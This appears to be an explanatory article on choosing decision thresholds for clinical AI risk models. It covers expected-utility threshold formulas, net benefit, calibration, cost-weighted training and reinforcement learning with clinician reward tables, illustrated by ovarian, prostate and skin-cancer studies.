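# Tuning the decision thresholds of clinical AI to human preferences, with and without reinforcement learning

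## How a probability becomes a clinical decision

Clinical risk models, from short formulas with a handful of inputs to neural networks that read images, estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will suffer some event. Someone must still choose the decision threshold, which is the estimated probability above which the system recommends acting, for example by taking a biopsy, operating or calling the patient back. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Unless the model is perfect, no threshold avoids both false alarms and missed disease, so whoever sets it must judge which error is worse.

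Developers can build that judgement into a system in several ways. They can move the threshold of a finished model, or weight the two kinds of error differently during training. They can use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible, and let clinicians set the points, as Barata and colleagues did for skin cancer in 2023. With a language model, they can state the priorities in words. All of these methods rest on a short piece of decision theory that entered medicine in the 1970s.

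### One risk, two decisions

Suppose a man has a raised level of prostate specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that doctors use as a warning sign of prostate cancer, and a model puts his risk of a high-grade (aggressive) tumour at 8%. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) quote a urologist who would not want to do more than 10 biopsies to find one such cancer, which implies a threshold of about 10%. The same urologist can imagine colleagues doing biopsies at 6% or 7%. Those colleagues would do a biopsy on this man and the quoted urologist would not, even if they all accepted the model's estimate.

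Both doctors have read the evidence correctly. A biopsy is unpleasant and leads to infection in around 4% of cases, and most cancers are still curable if the biopsy comes later. Sensible people disagree, within limits, about how much a delayed diagnosis matters compared with an unnecessary biopsy. The urologist thinks nobody should have a biopsy if their risk of cancer is below 5%, partly because that risk should exceed the risk of infection, and cannot imagine many patients refusing one if their risk is above 20%.

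Patients, families and insurers can disagree in the same way. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a short but otherwise healthy 14-year-old boy who might receive growth hormone. His doctor may be concerned about the rare side effects of two years of daily injections and the good chance that he will gain little or no height. The boy may think even a possible two centimetres is worth the trouble, and the insurer may have a different view from either. Specialists argue about the diagnosis in such cases, but Yu and colleagues think at least as much of the controversy comes from the trade-off between benefits and risks.

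Decision analysts therefore separate the probability of each outcome from its utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is for a given person. Collecting more tumour images can correct a wrong probability, but not a wrong estimate of how much a man minds a biopsy.

### Counting the errors

Vickers and colleagues work through an invented study of 100 men with raised PSA, of whom 25 have high-grade cancer. A new blood marker is high in 72 men, and the doctor biopsies only those 72.

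| | High-grade cancer | No high-grade cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker high, biopsy | 22 true positives | 50 false positives | 72 |
| Marker low, no biopsy | 3 false negatives | 25 true negatives | 28 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed case. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease that the test flags, here 22 of 25, or 88%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease that the test does not flag, here 25 of 75, or 33%. Together, sensitivity and specificity give the test's operating point.

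A model that gives probabilities has an operating point for every threshold, while a marker that is only high or low has just one. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In their data, 41% of the tumours were malignant.

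| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% |
| 20% | 93% | 80% |
| 31% | 88% | 85% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% |

The sensitivity of ADNEX therefore depends on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system along this curve, and only a better or worse model has a different curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

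A model can rank people correctly without giving accurate probabilities, and vice versa. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that of 100 women with an estimate of 30%, about 30 turn out to have cancer. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of ADNEX on 894 women from a later study. ADNEX's AUC was 0.91, which means it ranked the women very well, but there were 23% more cancers than its estimates implied.

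### Deriving the threshold

Two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, published the rule that links values to thresholds in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the steps. A patient has the disease with probability p, and the doctor can treat or not. There are four possible results, each with its own utility:

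- U1: the patient has the disease and gets treatment
- U2: the patient does not have the disease and gets treatment
- U3: the patient has the disease and gets no treatment
- U4: the patient does not have the disease and gets no treatment

The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible results, with each result counting in proportion to its probability:

Treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

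Do not treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

At the threshold the two are equal. Setting them equal and collecting the terms gives

p × (U1 − U3) = (1 − p) × (U4 − U2)

The difference U1 − U3 is what a sick patient gains from treatment, the benefit. The difference U4 − U2 is what a healthy patient loses by it, the harm. Solving for p:

threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

A missed case forfeits the benefit of treatment, and a false alarm inflicts its harm. The cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm, is therefore the benefit divided by the harm. For a ratio of r to 1, the threshold is 1/(1 + r), which is 1/2 (50%) at 1:1, 1/6 (16.7%) at 5:1 and 1/20 (5%) at 19:1. At 5:1, if six patients each have a one-in-six risk and all are treated, on average one is sick and gains five units, and the other five lose one unit each, so the gains and losses cancel.

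For ovarian cancer, Wynants and colleagues estimate that death or severe illness affects 95% of women whose cancer is missed, 15% of those whose cancer is found and treated, 5% of those who have unnecessary surgery and 0% of healthy women left alone. The benefit of treating a cancer is 95 − 15 = 80 and the harm of unnecessary surgery is 5, so the benefit-to-harm ratio is 16:1 and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Dividing 95 by 5 would give 19:1, which is too high because some women die or become severely ill even after treatment.

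The threshold depends on the action as much as on the disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extreme examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Ordering another test is also an action, so Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single threshold with two in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and otherwise order the test and act on its result.

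This reasoning relies on simplifications, which Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*: the patient has one illness or none, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor must decide while the diagnosis is uncertain. The derivation also requires the utilities to stay the same whatever p is. Djulbegovic and colleagues found that this fails when the "disease" is the very event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, because the clot is then counted twice, as the disease and as its bad consequence. They instead take the underlying condition as certain and compare the risk of the event with the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. For example, if a drug did harm as serious as a clot in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, it would be worth taking above a clot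 risk of 2.5%. This correction matters for the many clinical models that predict future events.

A more basic objection is that nobody has utilities this exact. Sengupta and Panda (2026), in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, argue that patients can often rank outcomes, fearing a stroke more than a daily pill, without being able to say how many times more. Small changes in such crude inputs can flip the recommended action, so they would prefer rules that work well across the plausible values. A flip close to the threshold does little harm, because the two actions have nearly equal expected utility there: at a ratio of 9:1, treating a patient with an 11% risk gains 0.1 units of harm avoided, against 3 units for a patient at 40%. But the ratio itself may be very uncertain. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries put the reasonable thresholds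 for ADNEX anywhere from 5% to 40%, which correspond to ratios from 19:1 down to 1.5:1. For a woman with a 20% risk, that disagreement decides whether she has advanced surgery. The formula cannot settle it, but it can show each clinician which ratio goes with the threshold they already use.

### Net benefit

Once there is a threshold, it can also serve to judge the model. Vickers and Elkin proposed the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They assume that the risk at which a patient would choose treatment shows how that patient weighs the two errors, and they use the same weight to score the results. For N patients and a threshold t,

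net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor, the odds of the threshold, is 1/r: at 10% each false positive counts for one ninth of a true positive. In the study of 100 men, biopsy by marker at that threshold scores 0.22 − 0.50 × 1/9 = 0.164. The doctor could also ignore the marker and take a biopsy from everyone, which finds all 25 cancers at the price of 75 unnecessary biopsies and scores 0.25 − 0.75 × 1/9 = 0.167. Other thresholds give other results on the same counts:

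| Threshold | Cost ratio | Biopsy for all | Biopsy if marker high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19:1 | 0.211 | 0.194 |
| 10% | 9:1 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 20% | 4:1 | 0.063 | 0.095 |

The marker's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row. Compared with biopsy for all, using the marker spares 25 men a biopsy and misses three cancers, or about eight biopsies spared for each cancer missed. Using the marker is better for a man who thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as a needless biopsy, but biopsy for all is better for a man who thinks it is 19 times as bad. The two policies break even at a threshold of about 11%. A decision curve plots net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds, so researchers can compare models without first agreeing on one ratio. They still have to find out from clinicians and patients what that range is.

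### Why a higher AUC can leave decisions no better

Researchers tend to report the AUC first, but a model that ranks patients better may not lead to better care. The AUC summarizes the whole ROC curve, including thresholds no doctor would use, while a clinic works at only one point on it. Sengupta and Panda add that a better model can make every estimate more accurate and still leave most patients on the same side of the threshold, so their treatment does not change.

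The best point on the ROC curve depends on values and on how common the disease is. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the slope at this point equals the ratio of harm to benefit divided by the odds of the disease. With 41% of tumours malignant and a benefit-to-harm ratio of 9:1, the slope is about 0.16. In the ADNEX figures above, lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% adds 4 points of sensitivity and 10 points of false positives. That is a slope of 0.4, well above 0.16, so the change is well worth it. Lowering the threshold further to 6% adds only 1 point of sensitivity and 9 points of false positives, which is not worth it because the slope is 0.11. Two models with the same area under the curve can have quite different curves in this region.

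The AUC also ignores calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, but would put even women at extreme risk below any sensible threshold. Milder miscalibration also shifts the best cut-off. In their 894 women, with a missed cancer counted as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off that gave the lowest weighted total of errors was 6%, while the formula gives 10%. The formula assumes calibrated probabilities, and ADNEX's were too low. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two prostate models, one of which had a higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but some miscalibration. A urologist could not tell from those facts alone which model to use.

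A model with an excellent AUC can still be only slightly better than treating everyone. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for every woman would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The difference was small because nearly half of these women had cancer, so operating on all of them was already close to the right policy for anyone with a 10% threshold.

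### The 50% cut-off

Many classification programs label a case positive by default when its probability exceeds 50%. By the formula, this threshold is right for someone who thinks a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, so it reflects a preference even though it looks neutral.

Among 1,000 women like those in the data of Wynants and colleagues, 410 would have cancer. With a threshold of 50%, ADNEX would miss about 98 of these cancers and raise 59 false alarms, while with a threshold of 10% it would miss about 12 and raise 177. The lower threshold finds 86 more cancers but raises 118 more false alarms, or about 1.4 for each additional cancer found. Anyone who thinks missing an ovarian cancer is more than 1.4 times as bad as unnecessary surgery should prefer 10% to 50%. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, is still higher at 50%, with 157 errors per 1,000 women against 189,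 because it weights both kinds of error equally.

A developer who defaults to a 50% threshold because the relative harms of missed cases and false alarms are unknown is still assuming that they are equal. This 1:1 ratio is as definite a claim as 9:1, and for serious disease it is much less believable. It lies outside the range that clinicians gave for ADNEX. A treatment as toxic as chemotherapy may justify a threshold of 50% or far higher, but the developer should then state that toxicity is the reason.

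When an outcome is less common, a model used at the default threshold of 50% can miss most cases. Karahan, Özdemir and Kına (2026), in *Integrated nutritional–inflammatory and frailty-based model for mortality risk stratification*, predicted death within a year of hip fracture surgery in 517 patients, of whom 149 died. At 50%, their model flagged 19 of the 149 deaths, a sensitivity of 12.8%, with a specificity of 95.1%. At 30%, it flagged 87 of the deaths, and specificity fell to 65.5%. The model is weak, with an AUC of 0.678, and changing the threshold cannot fix that, but the results at 50% alone would make it look nearly useless for finding patients at risk.

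Karahan and colleagues chose 34%, the threshold that maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Smits (2010) showed in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that this choice, which also looks purely statistical, implies a cost ratio that depends on how common the disease is. Where 29% of patients die, as here, maximising the index gives a missed death the weight of about 2.5 false alarms. On a ward where 5% die, it would give a missed death the weight of 19, even if the doctors and patients on both wards held the same values.

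## Thresholds, weighted training and reward tables compared

Suppose someone thinks a missed melanoma is five times as bad as an unnecessary excision. Developers can apply a threshold of 1/6 to a finished model's probabilities, give errors on melanomas five times the weight in the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), or set the rewards of a reinforcement learning system to reflect this preference. For a single decision based on accurate probabilities, all three methods lead to the same action. They can lead to different actions when the probabilities are inaccurate, data are scarce or one decision affects the next. They also differ considerably in how much work it takes to change the preference.

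### One lesion, one reward table

In an invented example, a model estimates from a photograph that a dark spot has a 20% probability of being melanoma, 10% of being basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads) and 70% of being a harmless mole. The doctor can excise the spot or dismiss it. Some dermatologists have written a reward table that gives points to each combination of true diagnosis and action.

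| | Melanoma (20%) | Basal cell carcinoma (10%) | Mole (70%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excise | +5 | +3 | −1 | +0.6 |
| Dismiss | −5 | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |

The sums work as they did for expected utility:

Excise: 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.6

Dismiss: −0.2 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = −0.5

Excision is the best choice even though the spot is most likely a mole. The best action can be the one that suits a less probable diagnosis, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, regards as the essence of the subject. His example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

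If melanoma and mole are the only possibilities, the table favors excision over dismissal when the probability of melanoma exceeds 1/6. Excision gains 10 points for a melanoma (from −5 to +5) and loses 2 points for a mole (from +1 to −1), so harm / (harm + benefit) is 2/(2 + 10), and the ratio of benefit to harm is 5:1. For basal cell carcinoma versus a mole, the gain is 5 points, so the ratio is 2.5:1 and the threshold is 2/7, or 29%. Comparing only the penalties, −2 and −1, and ignoring the rewards would wrongly give 2:1.

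The choice depends only on the differences between the actions' rewards, so adding a constant to every action's reward for one diagnosis does not change it. Suppose the dermatologists add 5 points to both melanoma entries, making them +10 and 0. Each action's expected reward rises by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, to +1.6 and +0.5, and excision still leads by 1.1. In general, adding c points to a diagnosis with probability p raises every action's expected reward by p × c. Multiplying the whole table by a positive number does not affect the choice either. A table with two diagnoses and two actions has four entries, but Elkan shows that one threshold determines every decision.

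People who fill in reward tables can easily measure different entries from different baselines. Elkan criticises a cost table published with a set of German credit data, which charges a bank 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. Refusing an applicant leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both entries for refusal should be equal. The table therefore gives the wrong total profit, but it still leads to the right loans, because subtracting 1 from both entries for good customers corrects it without changing any decision. The same mistake in a table filled in by dermatologists would not change the recommendations, but it would make total points unreliable for comparing clinics that see different mixes of disease.

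### Error costs in the training loss

Cost-sensitive learning is the part of machine learning that deals with errors that are not equally serious, and one of its standard methods is to give some training examples more weight than others. Elkan proved that if the finished classifier will use a 50% cut-off but should behave as if its threshold were t, the developer should multiply the weight of every healthy example by t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 1/6 the factor is 1/5, so each mole counts one-fifth as much as a melanoma. Developers who cannot set weights can resample the data by duplicating melanomas or discarding moles.

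The weights also change the meaning of the output. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, derive what an ideally trained weighted model reports. With two diagnoses, a true probability p and a weight of w on the disease, the output is

w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)

With a weight of 5, a spot whose true probability of melanoma is 1/6 gets an output of 50%, as intended, and one whose true probability is 20% gets 56%. The 56% already includes the preference, so a doctor should not quote it to a patient as a risk. A clinic that also lowered the threshold to 1/6 would apply the preference twice. It would excise every spot with a true probability above 1/26, or about 4%, as if a missed melanoma were 25 times as bad as an unnecessary excision.

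Many developers instead change the weights because the disease is rare and they want equal numbers of sick and healthy patients in training. Doing so weighs missed cases against false alarms at a ratio nobody chose. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested the practice on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours. In their training data 19% of the tumours were malignant, so balancing the two groups gave each cancer the weight of about 4.2 benign tumours. The rebalanced models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of roughly 3.7 to 4.5, much as the formula predicts, and their AUC was no better.

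At the default threshold of 50%, the models trained on the original data had a sensitivity of only about 30% and a specificity of 96%, while the rebalanced models detected around 70% of cancers. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got much the same sensitivity and specificity as the rebalanced models by lowering the original models' threshold to 19%. Taking the rebalanced models' probabilities at face value was also dangerous, because at thresholds of 30% or more their net benefit was negative, which is worse than treating nobody.

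Larger tests on real patients had similar results. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) used three rebalancing methods to retrain clinical risk models on ten datasets with a total of 605,842 patients. None improved the AUC, which fell by 0.002 to 0.01, and calibration generally got worse. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reported better results for SMOTE, a method that creates artificial patients by interpolating between real ones. In models built from many decision trees, SMOTE did little damage to calibration and usually made up for it with better ranking, whereas randomly discarding healthy cases did severe damage when the disease was rare. But SMOTE caused the largest loss of AUC of the three methods in Andersen and colleagues' clinical datasets, so the case for using it in medicine looks weak.

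These studies rebalanced the data without starting from a preference, but Autor and colleagues tested weights that expressed one. They trained one set of neural networks on chest X-rays, counting a missed pneumonia 99 times as heavily as other errors. They trained another set without weights and applied the 99:1 ratio to the finished probabilities. The networks trained without weights did better even on the weighted loss, with an average loss of 0.749 against 0.805 over five runs. Weighted training did modest harm at most to the final classifications. Without it, their score was about 6% higher for pneumonia and 2% higher for a collapsed lung, with no difference for an enlarged heart.

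The formula for the weighted output helps to explain the result. At a weight of 99, an X-ray with a 10% probability of pneumonia should get an output of 92%, and one with a 50% probability should get 99%. Separating those two patients barely reduces the loss, so training does little to separate them. The preference still has to be applied at some stage, since networks trained without weights and left unadjusted did worse on the weighted measures than those trained with weights.

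Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, studied error costs that vary from case to case. In one dataset, for detecting high blood pressure, an error cost more the further the patient's reading was from the cut-off of 130. They tried weighting, resampling and predicting the costs directly, with inconsistent benefits. They cite Byrd and Lipton, who found that the effect of weights fades as large networks train, if the networks can completely separate the training examples.

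The case for weighted training may be stronger when the model is too simple for the problem. A straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, but a loss that reflects the decision can make the line fit best where the decision is close. In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) mathematically compared training directly for the decision with estimating first and deciding afterwards, for decision problems in general. Training directly for the decision was better when the model had the wrong form, while estimating first could be better when the form was nearly right. A short formula with three inputs may have the wrong form, so a developer could reasonably try both. For most clinical models, the evidence favours Elkan's (2001) advice to train on the data as they are and then work out the best decision from the probabilities.

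### Reinforcement learning on the same table

In reinforcement learning, a program observes a situation, called the state, then acts and receives a reward or penalty. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 clinical studies. The typical problem in these studies was a treatment that doctors adjust as the patient responds, such as a drug dose.

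Q-learning is one way to find a good policy. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total reward expected from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) describes Q-learning as a form of regression in which the program predicts the Q-value of each action under the best policy and then takes the action with the highest prediction. In deep Q-learning, a neural network makes the predictions.

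Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, applied this to pictures of skin lesions. They trained a supervised model to recognise seven diagnoses. The state consisted of that model's seven probabilities for a picture and the numbers it uses to summarise the image. The actions were diagnoses in one version and treatments in others, and the rewards came from tables that dermatologists had written. A second, small network then predicted the Q-value of each action.

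For a single decision, this procedure should end up with the same sums as the invented table above. The argument has three steps.

1. For a picture x, the diagnosis is d with probability P(d | x), and action a then earns R(a, d) points. The action does not alter the diagnosis and nothing follows it, so its Q-value is simply its average reward:

   Q(x, a) = sum over all d of P(d | x) × R(a, d)

2. During training the network makes a prediction q and sees a reward r, and training reduces the average of (r − q)². This average equals the variance of r plus (mean of r − q)². The variance does not depend on q, so the best prediction is the mean reward, which is Q(x, a).

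3. The policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of a supervised model by the same table gets the same sums and picks the same action.

For the dark spot, an ideal Q-network would output +0.6 for excision and −0.5 for dismissal. For the two methods to agree, they must have the same information. If the Q-network receives only the supervised model's probabilities, it is enough for those probabilities to be calibrated. If it also receives details of the image, the probabilities must also be correct given those details.

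The result still holds if the program sees many unrelated patients in a row. The next patient's lesion does not depend on what the doctor did for the current patient, so future rewards add the same amount to the value of every action. Barata and colleagues grouped their pictures into sequences of 12 to 250 and found that the length made only a marginal difference, as one would expect.

Reinforcement learning normally also needs exploration, which means trying actions that do not look best to learn their rewards. Barata and colleagues set the exploration rate to 0.2, so the program chose at random about one time in five during training. Exploration is not strictly necessary with labelled pictures, because once the diagnosis is known, the table gives the reward of every action, including those the program did not take. A contextual bandit is a one-step problem in which each case comes with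 its own information and the program receives only the reward of the action it chose. *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2011) notes that this problem would be equivalent to cost-sensitive classification if the rewards of all actions were revealed.

The program needs to explore when it has to learn from the results of treatment instead of from labels. A dismissed lesion does not go to the pathologist, so the doctor may never find out what excising it would have achieved. Learning this would require sometimes giving real patients the treatment that looks worse.

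The second step of the proof assumes squared error, but many deep Q-learning programs use a different loss. Barata and colleagues used the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. Similar losses are common in deep reinforcement learning, according to *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022). They limit the influence of extreme rewards, so the prediction that minimizes the loss can differ from the mean. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (2026) gives the example of an action that earns 100 points 1% of the time and otherwise nothing. Its mean reward is 1, but the Huber loss leads to an estimate of about 0.01.

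A reward table for a dangerous and uncommon disease similarly contains large numbers that seldom apply. If the Huber loss in the invented example treats errors above 1 point as large, the best predictions are −0.57 for excision and +0.57 for dismissal, so the system dismisses the spot. Any cut-off below about 2.4 points reverses the choice. Barata and colleagues do not state their cut-off. Their system did become more sensitive to melanoma, so the loss cannot have cancelled the effect of the dermatologists' preferences, but it may have weakened it.

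### Where the methods come apart

Poor calibration can make the formula's threshold wrong, as it did for ADNEX. Suppose the choice is between melanoma and mole, and a quarter of the spots given an estimate of 10% are melanomas. With a threshold of 1/6, the doctor dismisses them all. By the reward table, excising such a spot is worth +0.5 points on average and dismissing it −0.5, so each dismissal loses 1 point compared with excising it. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, show that this loss is always proportional to the distance between the true frequency and the threshold. They also prove that recalibrating the model and then using the ideal threshold gives the best decisions possible from its estimates alone. If higher estimates always go with higher true frequencies, adjusting the threshold instead of recalibrating works equally well.

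Neither repair helps with hidden subgroups. For example, two equally common kinds of spot might both get an estimate of 15%, although 5% of one kind and 25% of the other are melanomas. The estimate would be perfectly calibrated, since 15% of all these spots are melanomas, but the doctor would wrongly dismiss the second kind. A Q-network that also receives details of the image could learn to tell the two kinds apart, but so could a better supervised model with the same details. This supports using more information, not reinforcement learning as such.

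With limited data, the two methods can differ even if they would agree given enough of it. A supervised model learns something relevant to every action from each labelled picture, while ordinary Q-learning learns less from the same picture because it updates its prediction only for the action it took. The choice of loss also affects how much data is needed. Wang and colleagues prove that when the best policy makes almost no costly errors, the excess cost of a policy learned with squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it can shrink in inverse proportion to the number itself, so halving the excess cost takes about twice as much data instead of four times as much. Frommeyer and colleagues write that reinforcement learning results are hard to reproduce, because they depend on chance and on many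 technical settings, and that for rare diseases there may be too few patients to train on at all.

A single threshold is not enough when there are several possible diagnoses. In the invented table, if a spot has a 20% probability of being melanoma and an 80% probability of being a mole, removing it has an expected score of +0.2 points and dismissing it −0.2, so it should be removed. If the 20% is for basal cell carcinoma instead, dismissing it scores +0.4 and removing it −0.2, so it should be dismissed. No single threshold for "cancer" can give both answers. Autor and colleagues note that it still works to compute the expected result of each action and choose the best, which is the general rule.

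The same rule covers extra actions. Suppose the doctor can also monitor the spot, which earns −1 for a melanoma and +0.5 for a mole. If those are the only two diagnoses, monitoring is best when the probability of melanoma is between 11% and 20%, with dismissal below that range and excision above it. The table sets both thresholds, so nobody has to choose them separately. As Elkan explains, an action that does worse than another for every diagnosis will never be chosen, which can expose a mistake in the table. If monitoring had earned −6 for a melanoma and 0 for a mole, for example, the system would never recommend it.

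Barata and colleagues built their threshold system differently for the version with several treatments. This version checked the probability of melanoma first, then that of any malignancy, then those of two less dangerous conditions, each against a threshold set by experts, who gave their rewards separately. A difference between this system and the reinforcement learning system could therefore come from the algorithm, the order of the checks, or experts whose thresholds did not match their rewards. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would also require multiplying the supervised model's probabilities by the reward table. Those probabilities would need recalibrating first, because the team had weighted the diagnoses by frequency in training.

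Reinforcement learning has an advantage when an action changes what the doctor can do or know later, because the action's value then depends on more than the current diagnosis.

### The cost of changing a preference

People weigh the errors differently, so a method that suits one fixed ratio of error weights may be awkward to use in a clinic that sees many kinds of patient.

| Method | What the model gives the doctor | How to change the preference |
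|---|---|---|
| Threshold or reward table applied after training | Probabilities | Enter a new threshold or table |
| Weighted training | Scores that already contain the cost ratio | Retrain, or undo the weights by formula |
| Q-learning | Expected points for each action | Retrain with a new table |

Perez-Lebel and colleagues list four situations in which it is worth adjusting a model's output without changing the model itself: the costs are unknown during training, they change over time, the model is expensive to retrain, or the user has no access to its internals. A hospital that buys a commercial system will often lack this access. Barata and colleagues themselves name retraining as a limitation of reinforcement learning and say that reinforcement learning is not necessarily the best way to include preferences. In the version with only two actions, their threshold system performed about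 as well as reinforcement learning.

Reward tables make preferences explicit and open to inspection. A doctor can see that a missed melanoma scores −5 points and discuss whether that is right. A supervised model can use the same table, so this advantage doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also makes the rest of the system harder to check. Anyone can compare a predicted risk of 20% with what happens to a hundred similar patients, but a Q-value of +0.6 combines the risk with the points in the table. With seven diagnoses and two actions, nobody can recover the seven probabilities from the two Q-values.

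The difference is greatest for a single patient. A woman might have a spot that has a 10% probability of melanoma and is otherwise a mole. Under the invented table, dismissal is better, scoring +0.4 points against −0.4 for excision. But her brother died of melanoma, and after talking with her doctor she rates a missed one at −15 instead of −5. The threshold falls from 1/6 to 1/11, and dismissal drops to −0.6, which makes excision better. With a calibrated model, the doctor can do this calculation during the appointment. A Q-network trained on the original table would keep recommending dismissal until someone retrained it.

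## The skin cancer experiment with a reward table

Melanoma is rarer than other skin cancers but has the highest death rate, while most moles are harmless. A system that picks the most probable diagnosis ignores this difference in danger. Barata and colleagues tested whether a reward table written by dermatologists would help. They evaluated their reinforcement learning system on its own, then as an aid to 89 dermatologists, and finally against ordinary thresholds in three simulated scenarios where it chose the treatment.

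### More melanomas found, more errors overall

The team first trained a supervised model on 10,015 dermatoscopic images, magnified pictures of the skin taken with a handheld instrument. The model distinguished seven diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a precancerous condition (actinic keratosis or intraepidermal carcinoma), moles, and three other kinds of benign lesion. Because most images in such collections show benign lesions, the team gave rare diagnoses more weight in training to maximize average sensitivity across the seven.

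They tested the model on 1,511 other images from six countries, 61% of them from Austria. The diagnosis was based on pathology in 786 cases, on the lesion not changing for more than 18 months in another 458, and on expert consensus in most of the rest.

Three dermatologists who co-wrote the paper, Harald Kittler, Philipp Tschandl and Veronica Rotemberg, agreed on the reward table in advance. The actions in this experiment were the seven diagnoses, and the rewards and penalties depended on the type of cancer. The Q-network processed the supervised model's image features in a single layer of 256 units and combined the result with that model's scores for the seven diagnoses.

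The rest of the training procedure came from DeepMind's work on video games. The program stored 10,000 past decisions and learned from samples of them. It also used a second, slowly updated copy of the network to estimate future rewards. That copy is useful in a game, where one move affects the next, but adds little when each picture is a separate problem.

| | Supervised model | Reinforcement learning |
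|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 61.4% (105 of 171) | 79.5% (136 of 171) |
| Sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma | 79.6% (74 of 93) | 87.1% (81 of 93) |
| Average accuracy | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Misclassified images | 298 | 333 |

The supervised model had classified most of the additional melanomas as moles. The 95% confidence intervals for melanoma, 54.1% to 68.7% and 73.5% to 85.6%, do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

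The last two rows of the table show that average accuracy and the number of errors both rose. This must be because "average accuracy" is the mean of the seven sensitivities, which gives the 35 vascular lesions as much influence as the 908 moles. The overall share of correct answers fell from 80.3% to 78.0%.

With reinforcement learning, the model correctly identified 31 more melanomas and 7 more basal cell carcinomas, but it made 73 more errors on the other five diagnoses, or about 1.9 for each additional cancer it recognised. That is a good trade for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is five times as bad as a wrong label on a less dangerous lesion. But a lower threshold for melanoma would also have traded one kind of error for the other, and in this first experiment Barata and colleagues compared the Q-network only with a supervised model that picked its most probable diagnosis. The result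 therefore shows that preferences can change what the system reports, but not that reinforcement learning is a better way to include them.

### Was the system less overconfident?

Barata and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning reduced the system's overconfidence. Their evidence is the Shannon entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities:

H = −(sum over all diagnoses of p × log₂ p)

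Entropy is zero when a model gives one diagnosis a probability of 100%, and about 2.8 bits when it gives all seven the same probability. The median entropy was 0.30 bits for the supervised model, roughly that of a 95% to 5% split between two diagnoses. For the reinforcement learning model it was 1.46 bits, close to that of a split of 50%, 35% and 15% among three. On the images each model got wrong, the median was 1.13 bits for the supervised model and 1.81 bits for the reinforcement learning model.

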